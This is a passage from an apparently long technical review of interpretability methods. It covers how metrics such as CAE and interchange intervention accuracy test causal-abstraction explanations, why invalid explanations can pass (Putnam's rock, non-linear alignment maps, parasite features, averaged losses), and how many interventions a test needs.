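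Méloux and colleagues handle this by letting the researcher declare some variables internal, which exempts them. In their adding circuit, the wires inside the gates are exempt. This is sensible for parts that only pass a signal along, but the researcher has to know which parts those are. Declaring a and b internal would also exempt the backup path, and CAE would again miss it.

### A benchmark of ten systems

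To compare metrics, researchers need explanations already known to be right or wrong, which are rarely available for natural systems. Méloux and colleagues therefore assembled ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations, then introduced errors into the explanation, the map or the system.

| System | Low-level model | High-level model | One planted error | Samples per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
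| Two-bit adder | Individual wires | Arithmetic on small numbers | OR in place of XOR | 1,000 |
| One-bit adder | Transistor voltages | Logic gates | OR in place of XOR | 250 |
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Gas law | Wrong power of temperature | 10 |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Lotka–Volterra equations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast | 50 |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | No diffusion | 30 |
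| Heat in two dimensions | 16 × 16 vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Diffusion ten times too fast | 5 |
| Magnet | Simulated atoms and their spins | Spins on a rigid grid | Coupling twice too strong | 30 |
| Ranking network | Transformer built by Tracr | Ranking program | Ranks reversed | 100 |
| Fruit-fly genes | Gene network across six cells | One on/off rule | Rule reversed | 200 |
| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit stuck at 0 | 200 |

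They ran more than thirty metrics on these systems and rescaled each to run from 0 (no error) to 1. A metric passed if it gave at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. They also computed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on these cutoffs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen invalid explanation scores worse than a randomly chosen valid one.

The causal abstraction metrics, including IIA and CAE, had the highest AUROC and worked on the widest range of systems. Many other metrics failed in more basic ways than missing hidden errors. Some applied only to systems that change over time, and Sobol indices and the information bottleneck assigned high error even to valid explanations.

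The comparison is less favourable to CAE than it looks, because most of the ten systems do not test what distinguishes CAE from a functional metric. Only the two-bit adder's explanation has a variable between its inputs and outputs, the internal carry. The gas explanation, like the others, has none and computes pressure directly from volume and temperature. Intervening on volume or temperature changes an input, and setting the pressure in both models just makes them agree. In such systems CAE is effectively a functional metric, so any advantage over squared error must come from how researchers sample the inputs or scale the scores.

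The planted errors have the same limitation. Only one of the 28, the adder's inverted carry, leaves every output unchanged. Eight add noise to the low-level system, so the explanation may still have the right causal structure. Ordinary metrics have a fair chance of catching most of the 28 errors.

Scaling can decide whether a metric passes. The benchmark computes R² relative to the spread of the high-level outputs, then uses (1 − R²)/2 as the error. For model C, the faulty explanation with y = 2m, R² is 0.825 and the error is 0.0875, so it would pass as valid. Without the division by two, the error would be 0.175, and the metric would correctly reject model C. Méloux and colleagues also chose the pass marks after seeing the scores.

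Some competing metrics were at a further disadvantage. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they computed several of the Sobol indices from too few samples, and that the poor results are therefore not evidence against the indices. They describe the main comparison as free of sampling limits, but each score comes from only five samples for two-dimensional heat and ten for the gas. Repeating the calculation makes the average more stable but does not remove the bias that small samples cause in scores such as KL divergence. Three of the other metrics, including the causal information bottleneck, include a version of CAE that lacks the unmapped-variable test, so they are not independent competitors.

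### What the gas adds

The gas example provides evidence that CAE works as a graded score. Méloux and colleagues changed the ideal gas law so that pressure depended on temperature raised to a power α, where the correct value is 1. CAE was close to 0 at α = 1 and rose steadily as α moved away from 1 in either direction, reaching about 0.7 at α = 0.5 and 0.42 at α = 1.5. CAE also rose with density, as expected, because the ideal gas law ignores the forces between particles.

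The density test was repeated with the Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the forces between particles and for their size. The equation's error stayed below 0.05 at densities where the ideal gas law was failing, but both had failed by a density of 0.45 in the simulation's units.

For a thin gas, the ranking is less clear. Méloux and colleagues describe the Van der Waals equation as slightly better in most conditions, but in their results it has the lower error in only one of three. Its error is 0.0135 against 0.0231 when predicting pressure, 0.0520 against 0.0397 for volume, and 0.0435 against 0.0278 for temperature. With ten samples per score, differences this small may mean little. CAE separated good laws from bad ones here, but these results do not show that it can rank two good ones.

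### Results on the six hidden errors

The six small cases are a better test of the central claim, because their errors cannot be detected from outputs without interventions. For each case, Méloux and colleagues calculated every applicable metric 100 times on the valid version and 100 times on the invalid one. They then compared the two sets of scores with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set tends to rank higher than the other.

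No observational, functional or representational metric separated all six pairs. The table gives the results for the interventional metrics, along with the result IIA should give if it follows its usual definition. The numbers come from the original experiments.

| Case | IIA as reported | IIA by its usual definition | CAE without the unmapped-variable test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden resource | Missed | Misses | Missed | Caught |
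| 2. Backup path | Missed | Misses | Missed | Caught |
| 3. Wrong intermediate value | Missed | Misses | Caught | Caught |
| 4. Spurious mediator | Caught | Catches | Caught | Caught |
| 5. Unreached state | Caught | Misses | Caught | Caught |
| 6. Missing link | Missed | Catches | Caught | Caught |

The benefit of disturbing unmapped variables is clearest in the hidden resource case, where CAE was near 0 without the disturbance and near 1 with it. But this gain was certain in advance, because a metric can't detect the resource's effect if the resource is never disturbed.

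These two small cases also provide almost all the evidence for the test. Most of the ten larger systems have no unmapped variables to disturb, so CAE is the same metric with or without the test, apart from sampling noise. Méloux and colleagues name the two-bit adder and the gene network as the exceptions, but in their detailed description, the adder has no unmapped variables either. In the gene network, the unmapped variables are outputs in other cells, so disturbing them is unlikely to reveal much.

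Reading m is enough to expose the wrong intermediate value, but the benchmark's observational metrics and probes do not compare m's values in the two models. Other metrics miss the error, but this does not prove that detecting it requires an intervention.

### A discrepancy in the results for IIA

Two of the reported IIA results are the opposite of what IIA's definition implies. In the missing link case, the invalid explanation is model B, which had an IIA of only 25% in the worked example, so IIA should easily detect the error. In the unreached state case, copying never sets m to 1, the only value for which the two thresholds give different results, so IIA should be perfect for both the valid and the invalid explanation.

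The paper's description of how the team implemented IIA does not explain the reversal. According to the paper, the test copies the system's actual low-level values instead of choosing new ones with the same meaning. This is the usual procedure, and it makes no difference in the missing link case, where the map leaves values unchanged.

Noise could explain half of the discrepancy, because copying could expose the faulty threshold if noise sometimes pushed m close to 1. But noise would not stop IIA from detecting the missing link. Someone may instead have swapped the labels of Experiments 5 and 6 when reporting the results, which would mean that IIA detected exactly the two cases it should have. Nothing in the paper confirms this.

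In the unreached state case, Méloux and colleagues also report the odd result that full CAE separated the two versions less sharply than CAE without the unmapped-variable test. They explain that disturbing unmapped variables sometimes pushed the valid system into similar states and raised its error. Yet their description of the case mentions no unmapped variables, so the experiment they ran may differ from the one they describe. Checking their released code would be the way to find out.

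The discrepancy does not change the overall ranking. Under its usual definition, IIA still detects only two of the six errors, and CAE still detects the wrong intermediate value that IIA misses. But the discrepancy matters to anyone who uses the benchmark to decide whether IIA suits a particular kind of error. Taken literally, the results would suggest that IIA cannot detect a missing link, which is one of the errors it detects best.

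### How much the test favours its winner

Méloux and colleagues designed the benchmark, the six hidden errors and CAE, the metric that detected all six. They define a valid explanation as one that agrees with the system under interventions, and CAE estimates how far the two disagree under interventions. CAE therefore had an advantage, because the benchmark uses the same definition to determine which explanations are wrong.

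The result is still informative because a metric can follow the right definition and fail in practice, either by trying too few interventions or because noise hides the errors. CAE avoided both problems in the six cases. The mathematical argument also supports the finding that metrics fail if they never change anything inside the system, and that argument does not depend on who chose the examples.

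The claim that CAE suits complex systems in general has less support. The small cases each have only a few variables, and their designers knew where every error was. Nobody had to discover which unmapped variables mattered or which parts of a large network to declare internal. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding systems from other researchers and possibly evaluating metrics blind.

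## How an invalid abstraction can pass interventional tests

A single intervention on which the two models disagree refutes an explanation, but passing a set of tests is weaker evidence that the explanation is right. Full CAE caught every error in the six small cases, where the designers had fixed the map in advance and knew which variables to disturb. Researchers studying a trained neural network usually have to search for the map. They also tend to summarise many tests in one average and to copy values from ordinary runs. Each of these practices can let a wrong explanation pass.

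### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an extreme example of a map that is too free. He argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument step by step and replies to it.

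Putnam matches an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, to a system such as a rock, observed for seven minutes. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep altering it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ be the set of physical states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on. These sets do not overlap. Putnam then defines A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".

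| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical states of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Under this map, the rock goes through exactly the states that the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton, because Putnam builds the map after the run is known. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. If rocks carry out every computation, that theory implies that rocks have minds.

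Chalmers replies that the automaton's rules cover more than the one run that Putnam's map reproduces in the rock. "A is followed by B" has to hold however the system came to be in A, but if someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, it might have ended up in none of the seven sets. An automaton can also have rules for states that do not come up on a given run, such as "C is followed by D", and Putnam's map matches nothing in the rock to C. Chalmers doesn't object that a set like "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is unnatural, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural sets that could support that objection.

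### A clock, a dial and a list of inputs

Chalmers then shows that his own demand is surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose the system contains a clock, meaning any part that steps reliably through a sequence of positions whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting someone gives it. Take an automaton in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D and D to A. The map can assign its states like this:

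| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

In the actual run, the dial is at 1 and the system alternates between A and B. But if someone puts the system into C by setting the clock to 1 and the dial to 2, it moves to D, as the rule requires. Every rule now holds for hypothetical runs as well as the actual one, provided the clock never runs out of positions.

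Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to be worth matching, since all they can do is follow a fixed sequence. Automata with inputs are harder to match, but a system can still do it easily if it keeps a list of every input it has received. The map can then compute from the list which state the automaton would be in, and assign that state. Any system with the right outputs, a dial and such a list therefore implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. One of Chalmers's examples is a machine that prints 0 whatever it receives. With a dial and a list of inputs attached, it counts as implementing a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way, even though only the map tests for primes.

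Chalmers's remedy is to require that the high-level state have several components, each corresponding to its own physical region, and that the rules hold for every combination of their values. False matches are still possible in principle if every component stores a copy of the whole system's history, but with three components such a system triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can move a variable from one physical location to another. But he shows that without some requirement of this kind, dividing the state into components adds no constraint.

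Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* rejects appeals to runs that never happen. That dispute is about minds, and it does seem odd that disabling an idle part of a brain or computer could change what the system experiences. But an abstraction makes claims about interventions, including ones nobody carries out, so a mismatch under those interventions makes some of its claims false.

### Any algorithm in any network

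Researchers who look for an algorithm inside a neural network face a modern version of Putnam's problem. They usually search with distributed alignment search, which trains a reversible function, called an alignment map, to recode a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. The researcher reserves some of these numbers for a variable in the algorithm. Each test copies the reserved numbers from a source run into a base run, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish. Training adjusts the alignment map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. Researchers then judge the result by its IIA on new pairs of inputs.

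If the alignment map can be any reversible function, the search can succeed whatever the network is doing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
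3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct outputs for the task.

The second assumption corresponds to Chalmers's list of inputs. If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently unconstrained map can compute any function of the input from them. The fifth assumption corresponds to his condition that the system has the right outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as a stronger version of the older arguments about rocks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025).

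In outline, the theorem works because copying creates states that no input produces. Suppose the alignment map recodes a layer as a pair (v, w), where v is the value of the algorithm's variable and w identifies the input. Input p gives (0, p) and input q gives (1, q). Copying v from q into the run on p gives (1, p), which the map must convert back into activations. Because no input produces this pair, the map can send it to activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

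Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one of their tasks, a network had to decide whether two pairs are both matched or both unmatched, as the hand-built shape network did, but with lists of numbers instead of shapes. Linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of a trained network than in the earlier layers, which suggests that the two equality variables are hard to find there. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still exceeded 80% IIA on this yes-or-no task.

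The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The team tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest sizes ever learn the task. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of about 100% on untrained models of every size. These untrained models could not do the task, so the fifth assumption was false and the ability to pick the right name must have come from the map.

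The theorem does not guarantee that training can find the map. For a third matching-task algorithm, which only copies the first item into its internal variable, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the function they trained. Geiger and colleagues describe the required maps as strikingly difficult to find. That description fits this algorithm, but ordinary training found nearly perfect maps for the others.

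### Restricting the map

An alignment search determines what counts as "setting the variable" by looking for an edit that has the expected result. This is close to the circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues warn about, in which an action counts as the intended intervention only if its result fits the model. An alignment search is less circular because it must use the same map for every test, but this restriction becomes weaker as the map becomes more flexible.

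The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This fits the hypothesis that networks store each concept along a direction in activation space. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, IIA with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while IIA with a complex non-linear map was nearly 100% throughout. A linear map is therefore better for telling a network that can do the task from one that can't. However, Sutter and colleagues found that IIA with linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so a linear map can also supply part of the computation itself.

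Requiring linear maps can also rule out true explanations. Researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear code, and language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that a pretrained large language model uses a non-linear code for a variable that affects its output. That is a reason to start with linear maps, but it doesn't show that the restriction is correct.

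The constructive definition keeps Chalmers's requirement of separate parts by giving each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this grouping locates each high-level variable in the low-level model, which exact agreement under interventions does not do by itself. But an alignment map weakens the requirement because it can recode a layer before giving each variable its own place in the new code. To restore the full requirement, researchers would have to use groups of actual neurons, but that is often too strict. In trained networks that solve the matching task, for example, researchers found no groups of neurons for the two equality variables, although a simple rotation revealed the variables.

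Testing on new data can catch maps that have memorised their training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low. The maps that scored well were tested on new sentences, but with names that had appeared in training. Test data therefore has to differ from the training data in whatever the map may have memorised, such as the names, and some spurious maps could pass even then.

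### Spurious features found by linear maps

A small example shows how a linear map can find a variable that the network does not use. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly by some method of its own. One of its layers also contains a number d, which is 1 when the sum involves carrying a one and −1 when it does not. Nothing later in the network depends on d. The layer contains another number, s, which the network adds to its final answer, but s is 0 in every undisturbed run. A researcher looking for the carry can recode these numbers as

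a = d and b = s − 5d,

and treat a as the carry. Copying a from a source run and keeping b from the base run gives

s = 5(d_source − d_base).

Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not. Then s becomes 5 × (−1 − 1) = −10, and the answer falls from 91 to 81, as it would if the network used a as its carry. Copying from another sum with a carry changes nothing, which is also correct. But d is linked to the answer only through the researcher's recoding.

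Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a variable a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs into two classes with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two classes are tightly clustered and far enough apart along the first direction, and the second direction steers the output reliably. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. They conclude that agreement under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with these simple maps.

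They found parasite features in two language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. The first experiment used a deliberately nonsensical algorithm that gave masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The one-billion-parameter Pythia model has no such rule, but they still found a variable that appeared to implement it.

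The other experiment tested a hypothesis that researchers had proposed in an earlier benchmark, that models add two-digit numbers using a carry variable. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly freer map found one that passed the interventional test on new sums. When the team deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The team could also train maps in which the same carry signal changed the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as a step in addition.

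The deletion result is strong evidence but not proof. The 0.3-point drop was larger than the usual variation between random deletions, so the model may use these dimensions slightly. Networks can also compensate for deleted parts, which would hide the role those parts normally play.

The flaw in a parasite feature is harder to state exactly. With the linear map in place, the explanation agrees with the network on the tested interventions, and the definition of a valid abstraction requires nothing more for those interventions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues appeal to a further standard, that the two directions should not be causally unrelated in the network's own operation, but they acknowledge that this is difficult to define. In the small example, researchers can check this from the equations, which show that d affects nothing. In a large network, they have to rely on indirect evidence such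 as deletion.

Geiger and colleagues would still count such a network as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, because even a contorted map gives its user control by specifying which low-level edit produces each high-level change. In the small example, copying *a* does change the answer by 10. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations or after further training. If a child tells whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike by comparing two judgments of sameness, the child should also be able to do this with arrows once they can tell up from down. If the child fails, the original explanation was too broad.

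This account replaces the search for "natural" maps with a criterion researchers can test. It also suggests why the carry variable explains addition poorly, since deleting it barely affects the model's sums. But predicting more examples of the same kind is too weak a test, because the carry map passed on sums it had not been trained on.

### Errors that cancel in an average

Some tests have a simpler flaw. Causal scrubbing, developed at Redwood Research, tests an explanation of a network by replacing the network's internal values with values from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. If a part is irrelevant under the explanation, its replacement value can come from any input. If the explanation is right, these swaps should leave the network's performance unchanged. Researchers usually check this by comparing the average loss (the average error against the correct answers)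 before and after the swaps.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which this check fails. The task is to compute the exclusive-or of two bits. The network returns the first bit, but the explanation being tested is that it returns the second. According to that explanation, the first bit is irrelevant, so the test replaces it with a random value.

| Input | Correct answer | Network's output | Loss before swaps | Average loss after swaps |
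|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The swaps make the network worse on two inputs and better on the other two, so the average stays at 0.5 and the false explanation gets a perfect score.

This network does no better than guessing, but cancellation can also occur in one that has learned something. Another network is trained to add up a list whose last number is always 1 or −1, and it returns the correct sum plus 2. Its average error is therefore 2, whereas random answers would have an average error of 6. A false explanation of this network is that it ignores the last number. Swapping that number at random gives an error of 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average is still 2.

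Cancellation requires a network that makes mistakes, because if the original loss is 0 on every input, swaps cannot lower it. In the same experiments, wrong explanations were much easier to detect for a program that added four digits without error. Across 24 explanations that differed in the order of the additions, the loss grew with the number of steps an explanation got wrong.

Comparing the network's output before and after each swap removes the problem. In the list example, swaps change the output by 2 half the time, so the average change is 1 instead of 0. IIA and CAE compare the two models' outputs test by test, so gains and losses against the correct answers cannot cancel in this way. Choosing the swaps that make the explanation look worst is another option that would expose both false explanations, but it shows less about how wrong an explanation is.

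Replies to the post include a defence of the average. Someone who wants to know only why a network does well overall may not care about random interference that raises the loss on some inputs and lowers it on others. Comparing every output would count this interference against an otherwise good explanation. The counterargument is that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may matter a great deal on another. In the example given, the purpose of explaining the network's performance was to predict how it will generalise, and an explanation that left out such a mechanism could make those predictions wrong.

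### Too few kinds of intervention

An invalid explanation can also pass because the tests leave out the interventions that would show it is wrong. Interchange interventions copy only values that occur on real inputs, so they cannot reveal a wrong threshold at a value the system never reaches. A recursive version also copies values from runs that already contain a copied value. This reaches some new states, but every value still comes from a run on a real input.

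The theorem about arbitrary maps covers exactly these copied values, including the recursive kind. Testing other values would help only if the map assigned them high-level values in advance. In the formal definition that Geiger and colleagues use, the value map does not have to assign a high-level value to every low-level state. An intervention that produces a state without one has no high-level counterpart, so it cannot count as a failure.

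A restricted set of inputs can cause a subtler error. Suppose a system has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and computes m = x₁ and y = m. The second input has no effect. The explanation has a single input x, with m = x and y = m, and the map matches x to x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are equal on every input the researcher considers, the explanation passes every test:

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Intervention | y in the system | y in the explanation |
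|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | do(m = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | do(m = 0) | 0 | 0 |

Setting m to the value it already has changes nothing, so these tests cover every possible input and every value of m. Unlike a functional metric, they include interventions on an internal variable. Yet the explanation attributes the output to x₂, although x₁ produces it. For example, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the system gives y = 1 but the explanation gives 0.

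A defender could restrict the explanation to inputs where x₁ = x₂. All its predictions would then be correct, and explanations with limited scope are often useful. For example, a network may rely on a shortcut that works for almost all its inputs, and an account of the shortcut can be right about those inputs without covering the exceptions. But the restriction doesn't correct the account of the mechanism, because even on the input (1, 1), the 1 that reaches the output comes from x₁.

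The formal definition allows the error because validity is relative to a list of allowed interventions, and this list never varies the inputs separately. Adding interventions on x₁ alone would remove the ambiguity in this case, but more tests cannot remove it in general. For any set of inputs on which an explanation passes, someone could design a system that behaves the same way on that set but differently on another input.

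### States the system never enters

Setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0 might produce a situation that can never arise in practice. Whether a disagreement there should count against the explanation is disputed. The backup path raises the same question. If a and b are always 0 in a working system, an explanation that omits them is right about everything the system actually does, but the unmapped-variable test still rejects it.

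Critics of interventions in unnatural states can point to evidence that these states mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common intervention methods push a network's activations away from their natural distribution. In constructed examples, the unnatural activations switch on pathways that are otherwise inactive. The output can then match the researcher's hypothesis even though the network normally works differently. In the carry example, s acts as the inactive pathway, because it is always 0 until the researcher's edit changes it.

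Makelov and colleagues had described similar cases in 2024, calling them "interpretability illusions." In these cases, an edit combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues considered the resulting explanations unfaithful because the explanations rely on directions the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation in one layer may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions does not prove an explanation wrong.

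Unnatural states still matter because any intervention that separates models A and B must create a combination of x and m that never occurs naturally, such as x = 1 with m = 9. If we ignored all disagreement in unnatural states, we would have no evidence for preferring model A to model B.

One compromise is to allow unnatural combinations of values but require each copied value to be natural, as interchange interventions do. This separates models A and B but misses the unreached threshold and the backup path. These omissions matter if faults, edits or new inputs could put the system into the untested states.

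Another response is to measure how unnatural each state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the networks that score other models' answers, records the mean and spread of a component's natural activations and flags an edited activation if it is more than 2 times the spread away from the mean. The library labels the departure harmless if the edit has little effect on the result, and pernicious otherwise.

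Both steps are rough. For a single number with a bell-shaped distribution, about 5% of natural values lie beyond the default threshold of 2. But for a component of 100 numbers, an ordinary activation lies at a distance of about 10, so the default would flag almost everything unless the user adjusts it. The size of the effect is also an unreliable guide to whether an edit is misleading, because changing a variable the network really uses should have a large effect.

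*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes a training method that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. On artificial tasks, a version of it also made interventions work better outside the training distribution. However, natural-looking activations do not rule out parasite features. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that the steering direction may be active in ordinary runs, so an edit can move the network into a state it naturally enters on different inputs.

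## Choosing a metric for the claim being made

Some wrong explanations pass even interventional tests, so no metric can show that an explanation is right for every purpose. Researchers can instead start with the claim they want to make and run the interventions whose outcomes it predicts.

### Matching the test to the claim

An observational metric is enough for forecasting a system's outputs under unchanged conditions, and model B is as good as model A for this purpose. If the inputs may change, for example because two inputs that used to move together no longer do, a functional metric is needed because the tests have to vary the inputs.

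Testing a prediction about what happens when someone edits a part requires intervening on that part, over the range of values the editor might use. For example, a surrogate model for planning lockdowns needs to be tested on the kinds of lockdown under consideration.

A claim about how the system works goes further, because it implies predictions about changing several parts together and about the variables left out. Suppose a system copies x into both m₁ and m₂ and then computes

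y = m₁ + m₂ + (m₁ − x)(m₂ − x),

while the explanation has y = m₁ + m₂. Setting only one of the two variables leaves the other equal to x, so the product is 0 and the explanation gives the right answer. But if x is 1 and someone sets m₁ to 3 and m₂ to 4, the system gives 13 and the explanation gives 7.

| Claim | What the tests change | A wrong model that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs under unchanged conditions | Nothing | One that is wrong only about very rare inputs |
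| Response to new inputs | Inputs | One that is wrong only about a rare combination of inputs |
| Effect of editing one part | That part | One that is wrong about values nobody tested |
| How the system works | Several parts together, and the unmapped variables | One with a map fitted to the tests |

In three image classifiers built by Khanzadeh and colleagues, the same explanations can be right for one claim and wrong for another. Each image contains three digits. The first is a pointer that selects one of the other two, and the network reports whether the selected digit is 5 or more. According to all the candidate explanations, one particular unit registers the pointer's size and controls the selection. In these three networks, a separate component controlled the selection, so overwriting the unit had no effect.

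When the tests used only edited images, the surviving candidates correctly predicted the networks' answers to every permitted edit. When the team also allowed interventions on the unit and larger changes, the procedure approved candidates that were wrong about some of the permitted interventions in 97% of runs. It missed these errors because it tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree, and the candidates all agreed about the unit.

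### Does a failure matter if it never occurs in normal use?

Model B's error has no practical effect on a forecast under unchanged conditions if nobody will set m and no fault can move it. A researcher who needs only that forecast can make the narrower claim. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* names one such claim interchange abstraction, which means agreement on the states that copying can produce.

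The objection is weaker when conditions may change, because success in normal use can hide the weakness that matters. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained nine more classifiers on sets of images in which ink colour matched digit size 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. They then measured accuracy on images where the two matched, and checked how well the intended rule, which uses only the digits' shapes, predicted the classifiers' responses to small edits.

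| Colour matched size in training | Accuracy on matching images | Edits the intended rule mispredicted |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100.0% | 6% |
| 90% of the time | 99.5% | 2% |
| Half the time | 98.7% | 0% |

The more accurate the networks were, the less they agreed with the intended rule. For the networks with perfect accuracy, the rule mispredicted the results of 32% of interventions once the team allowed larger edits. In a related experiment, more training data reduced error on edited images to 3%, but only when one digit in ten had a random colour.

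The objection also fails if people want to use the explanation to repair or control the system. Their changes will put it in states that do not occur in normal use, and they cannot predict what will happen there from a record of normal use.

### Cheap scores as a first filter

Output scores are still worth computing first, because an error above the researcher's tolerance is enough to reject an explanation, at least with the map being tested. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the explanation is valid, so Méloux and colleagues call these scores "useful diagnostics, but not validity criteria".

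Only some scores can serve as this filter. Squared error is suitable because it is 0 whenever the two models' outputs agree. The information bottleneck can give high errors even to valid explanations, so it is unsuitable. A failed linear probe is also a poor reason to reject an explanation, since the system may store the variable in a non-linear form.

Comparing only outputs can save many runs when a search produces many candidates, because one stored set of ordinary runs is enough to score them all. Testing candidates under interventions takes new runs if they group the low-level variables differently, since each grouping needs different interventions.

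### How many interventions to test

Suppose each random test has probability p of revealing a failure. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, this is about 3/p.

In the backup path example, giving random values to m and the unmapped bits a and b reveals the failure in a quarter of tests, so the researcher needs 11 tests. If only half the tests disturb a and b, the failure appears in an eighth of tests, and the researcher needs 23.

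| Share of tests that reveal the failure | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 30 tests reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 11 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 8 | 23 | 98% |
| 1 in 15 | 44 | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3% |

The probability p depends on both the explanation's error and how the researcher chooses interventions. Model B is wrong whenever someone changes m, but if only one test in a hundred changes m, finding the error takes about 300 tests.

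If an explanation passes all 30 tests, the same formula gives 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 9.5%. An explanation that fails 5% of the time would still pass all 30 about a fifth of the time.

Méloux and colleagues report that CAE can converge with as few as 30 interventions, but that is the number used for each score. They compare 100 scores for a valid explanation with 100 for an invalid one, so the comparison uses 3,000 interventions on each version. This is also easier than testing a new explanation, where no version is already known to be valid. Even so, the gas simulation needed more than 30 interventions per score because its results vary more from run to run. The formula above assumes that a single failure is recognisable, but random variation can hide small failures or imitate them.

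In their experiment with list-ranking networks, the faulty explanation fails a test with probability 1 divided by the length of the list. For lists of 2 to 15 items, the number of tests needed grew in proportion to the length, as predicted. Their estimate of 2.5 tests per item matches the formula for a list of two but is slightly low for long lists. For 15 items, their 38 tests have a 93% chance of including a failure, and reaching 95% takes 44.

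Méloux and colleagues conclude that the number of tests needed to detect a failure depends on how rare the failure is, not on the network's depth or width. That is true for a given failure rate, but larger systems can have rarer failures. If a backup path activates only when ten unmapped binary variables are all 1, random values activate it on average once in 1,024 tests, and a 95% chance of activating it at least once requires 3,067 tests.

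Targeted tests can find rare failures sooner, but some tests should remain random. In the three classifiers whose selection bypassed the expected unit, twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false approvals. These interventions could find the error because they did not depend on disagreement among the candidates.

### Checking results while testing continues

The calculation above assumes that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, but researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results look convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not account for this repeated checking, because each extra look is another chance to be misled.

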